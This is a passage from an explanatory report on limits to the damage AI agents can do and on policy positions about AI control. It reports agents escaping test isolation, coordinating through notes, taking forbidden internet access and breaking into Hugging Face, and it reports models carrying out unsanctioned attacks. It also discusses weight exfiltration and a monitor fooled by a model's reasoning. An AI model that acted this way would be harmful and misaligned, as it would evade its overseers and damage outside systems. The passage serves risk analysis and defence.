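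That is a serious problem for harm limits, because they can weaken as agents become more capable. A spending cap, for example, is a rule in a program, and it holds only as long as the agent can't break into the server that runs it. This is a remote worry for the fictional shop, whose agent has an easy task and runs with safeguards on, but it may be the main worry for a company that tests the strongest models without safeguards.

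A limit that passed its test in spring may also fail in autumn, because models' abilities are growing quickly. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that two models soon beat the trend the AI Security Institute had estimated in February 2026, a doubling of cyber abilities every 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without safeguards, trailed by six to ten months in the Institute's 2025 tests. The Institute has since measured narrower gaps, though it doesn't know whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps. A deployer therefore has to plan for outside attackers with these abilities as well as for its own agent's mistakes.

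Defenders can use the same models. OpenAI now has its own models continuously attack its isolation to find weaknesses first. Its technical report also recommends several independent controls for each purpose, on the assumption that any one may fail. After the Zero Energy test, the UK's cyber security agency told organisations to reassess their resilience, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

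Greater ability would matter less if models were also becoming less likely to cross their limits, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's newer models improved on Mythos 5 in this respect, while the AI Security Institute found in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### Harms with no tolerable amount

Anyone who sets a harm limit assumes that some level of loss is survivable. A few harms have no survivable level, because a single event would be catastrophic and irreversible.

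If an agent publishes instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, for example, deleting the post achieves very little. Similarly, if someone steals a powerful model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the developer can't recall them, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In the loss formula, the loss per action has no known upper limit in these cases, and the unrecoverable share is 1. Caps on the rate and the total don't help if the first action does all the damage.

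Some physical limits still help when an agent crosses its other limits. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and the network lets out only 10 gigabytes a day, copying them out takes 100 days, which gives people time to notice. A page of instructions is far too small for a transfer limit to delay it, so the deployer has to keep such material away from the agent or keep the agent off any outside connection.

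For these harms, only the probability can still be controlled, and a harm limit leaves it out by design. Suppose each of ten companies has a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing such an event. Each could reasonably call itself careful, but the chance of at least one event over twenty years is 18%. Road crashes don't carry a comparable risk, since the worst kills a few dozen people and engineers then fix the junction. Vision Zero can treat the remaining deaths as temporary failures because the country survives each crash and learns from it.

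The deployer should therefore first ask whether its agent could cause a harm of this kind. A refund agent on a shop's payment system almost certainly could not, so the methods in this report apply directly. For an agent in a virus laboratory or inside an AI company's own research network, a number such as $5,000 would be falsely reassuring.

### Slow harms

Other harms build up from events that are each well within the limits. Suppose the shop's agent rounds every refund up by $2. At 20 refunds a day, that costs $14,600 a year, nearly three times the shop's limit for a single error, without triggering any cap. The shop would find the error only by periodically comparing refunds with the original prices.

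The break-in by OpenAI's agents also built up slowly. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May. Later that month, one of the company's teams noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alarm led staff to the test causing trouble, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the software service. OpenAI repaired it, removed a shared credential and restarted the tests on 7 July. Four days later, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. The managers leading the response had not understood what the messages meant.

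A limit on the size of a single event would have missed most of these steps, but a limit on their number might have worked. For example, a second breach of isolation within a month could halt all similar tests until someone has explained both breaches. OpenAI has adopted a stricter rule for its most severe alarms, under which staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

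### Three positions on damage limits

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that resilience should be the main policy. They see AI as a tool that people can control by familiar means, including least privilege, monitoring, fail-safes and circuit breakers. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which is what people allow it to do in the world, and think policy should concentrate on power. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, partly because companies have strong reasons not to give important work to a system that has failed at lesser jobs. They oppose attempts to keep AI in few hands because they think this would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

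Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos takes a similar view of the 2026 break-ins in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. He calls the Hugging Face case more of a containment story than an attacker story, and thinks the security fundamentals of the past three decades still decide the outcome. His view fits Anthropic's four incidents very well, since a closed connection would have prevented them all. It fits the Hugging Face case less well, because OpenAI had tested its sandbox and the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about.

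Anthropic treats limits as one layer of defense alongside alignment. It writes that secure infrastructure "will always be only one of several necessary layers of defense", and that Claude should behave well when the other layers fail. OpenAI also plans to invest in both limits and alignment. The argument is that a boundary and a well-behaved model fail for different reasons, so one can still prevent harm when the other fails. However, both companies earn money from building stronger models, and this position lets them continue. Anthropic does say that alignment and security must mature faster than capabilities, and supports a coordinated slowdown for that reason.

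Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reject both views for the most capable systems. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow modern AI through training without understanding the result, so its goals will differ from the ones they intended. They also expect an AI far more capable than people to defeat human safeguards in ways nobody had foreseen. They compare the problem to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't go and repair after launch. In their view, everyone would have to get it right the first time, with methods tested only on weaker systems. They therefore want an international agreement to stop building more powerful AI.

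All three positions are compatible with capping a shop's refunds. The dispute is about systems whose errors might cause harm with no upper limit, and about whether anyone should build them yet.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Better incident reports would help test Narayanan and Kapoor's position. Their case would be stronger if nearly all escapes came from open connections and forgotten passwords, while well-built boundaries held. To show this, companies would have to report how many attempts their boundaries blocked, which hardly any do now. They would also have to separate environments that someone had left open from those that agents forced open, a distinction missing from Bouke's count of 19.

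Another useful test would repeat the Zero Energy experiment with a security team, working monitors and no head start, then vary the capability gap between the two sides' models. The defenders might use the attacker's own model in one round, a model six months older in the next, and still older models after that. If the defence holds even when the gap is large, damage limits should remain useful for a long time. If a small gap is enough to defeat it, we shouldn't expect people to contain a system that is well ahead of them.

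The case for a layered defence depends on whether alignment training still works when the boundary is gone and the model believes the consequences are real. Researchers can't easily test this at present, because a safe test is a simulation and the models often say so. The case also depends on whether the layers fail independently, and the monitor that accepted Mythos 5's reasoning shows that they may not.

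None of this would fully answer Yudkowsky and Soares. They can reply that success against weaker systems shows little about a stronger one, which might behave well only until it no longer had to. Their critics can object that this claim is almost impossible to test before it is too late. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a member of the METR team raises a more practical version of the same worry, calling the break-in a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The choice therefore depends partly on whether the burden of proof falls on the people who want to build a stronger system, as Sweden placed it on road designers, or on the people who want to stop them.
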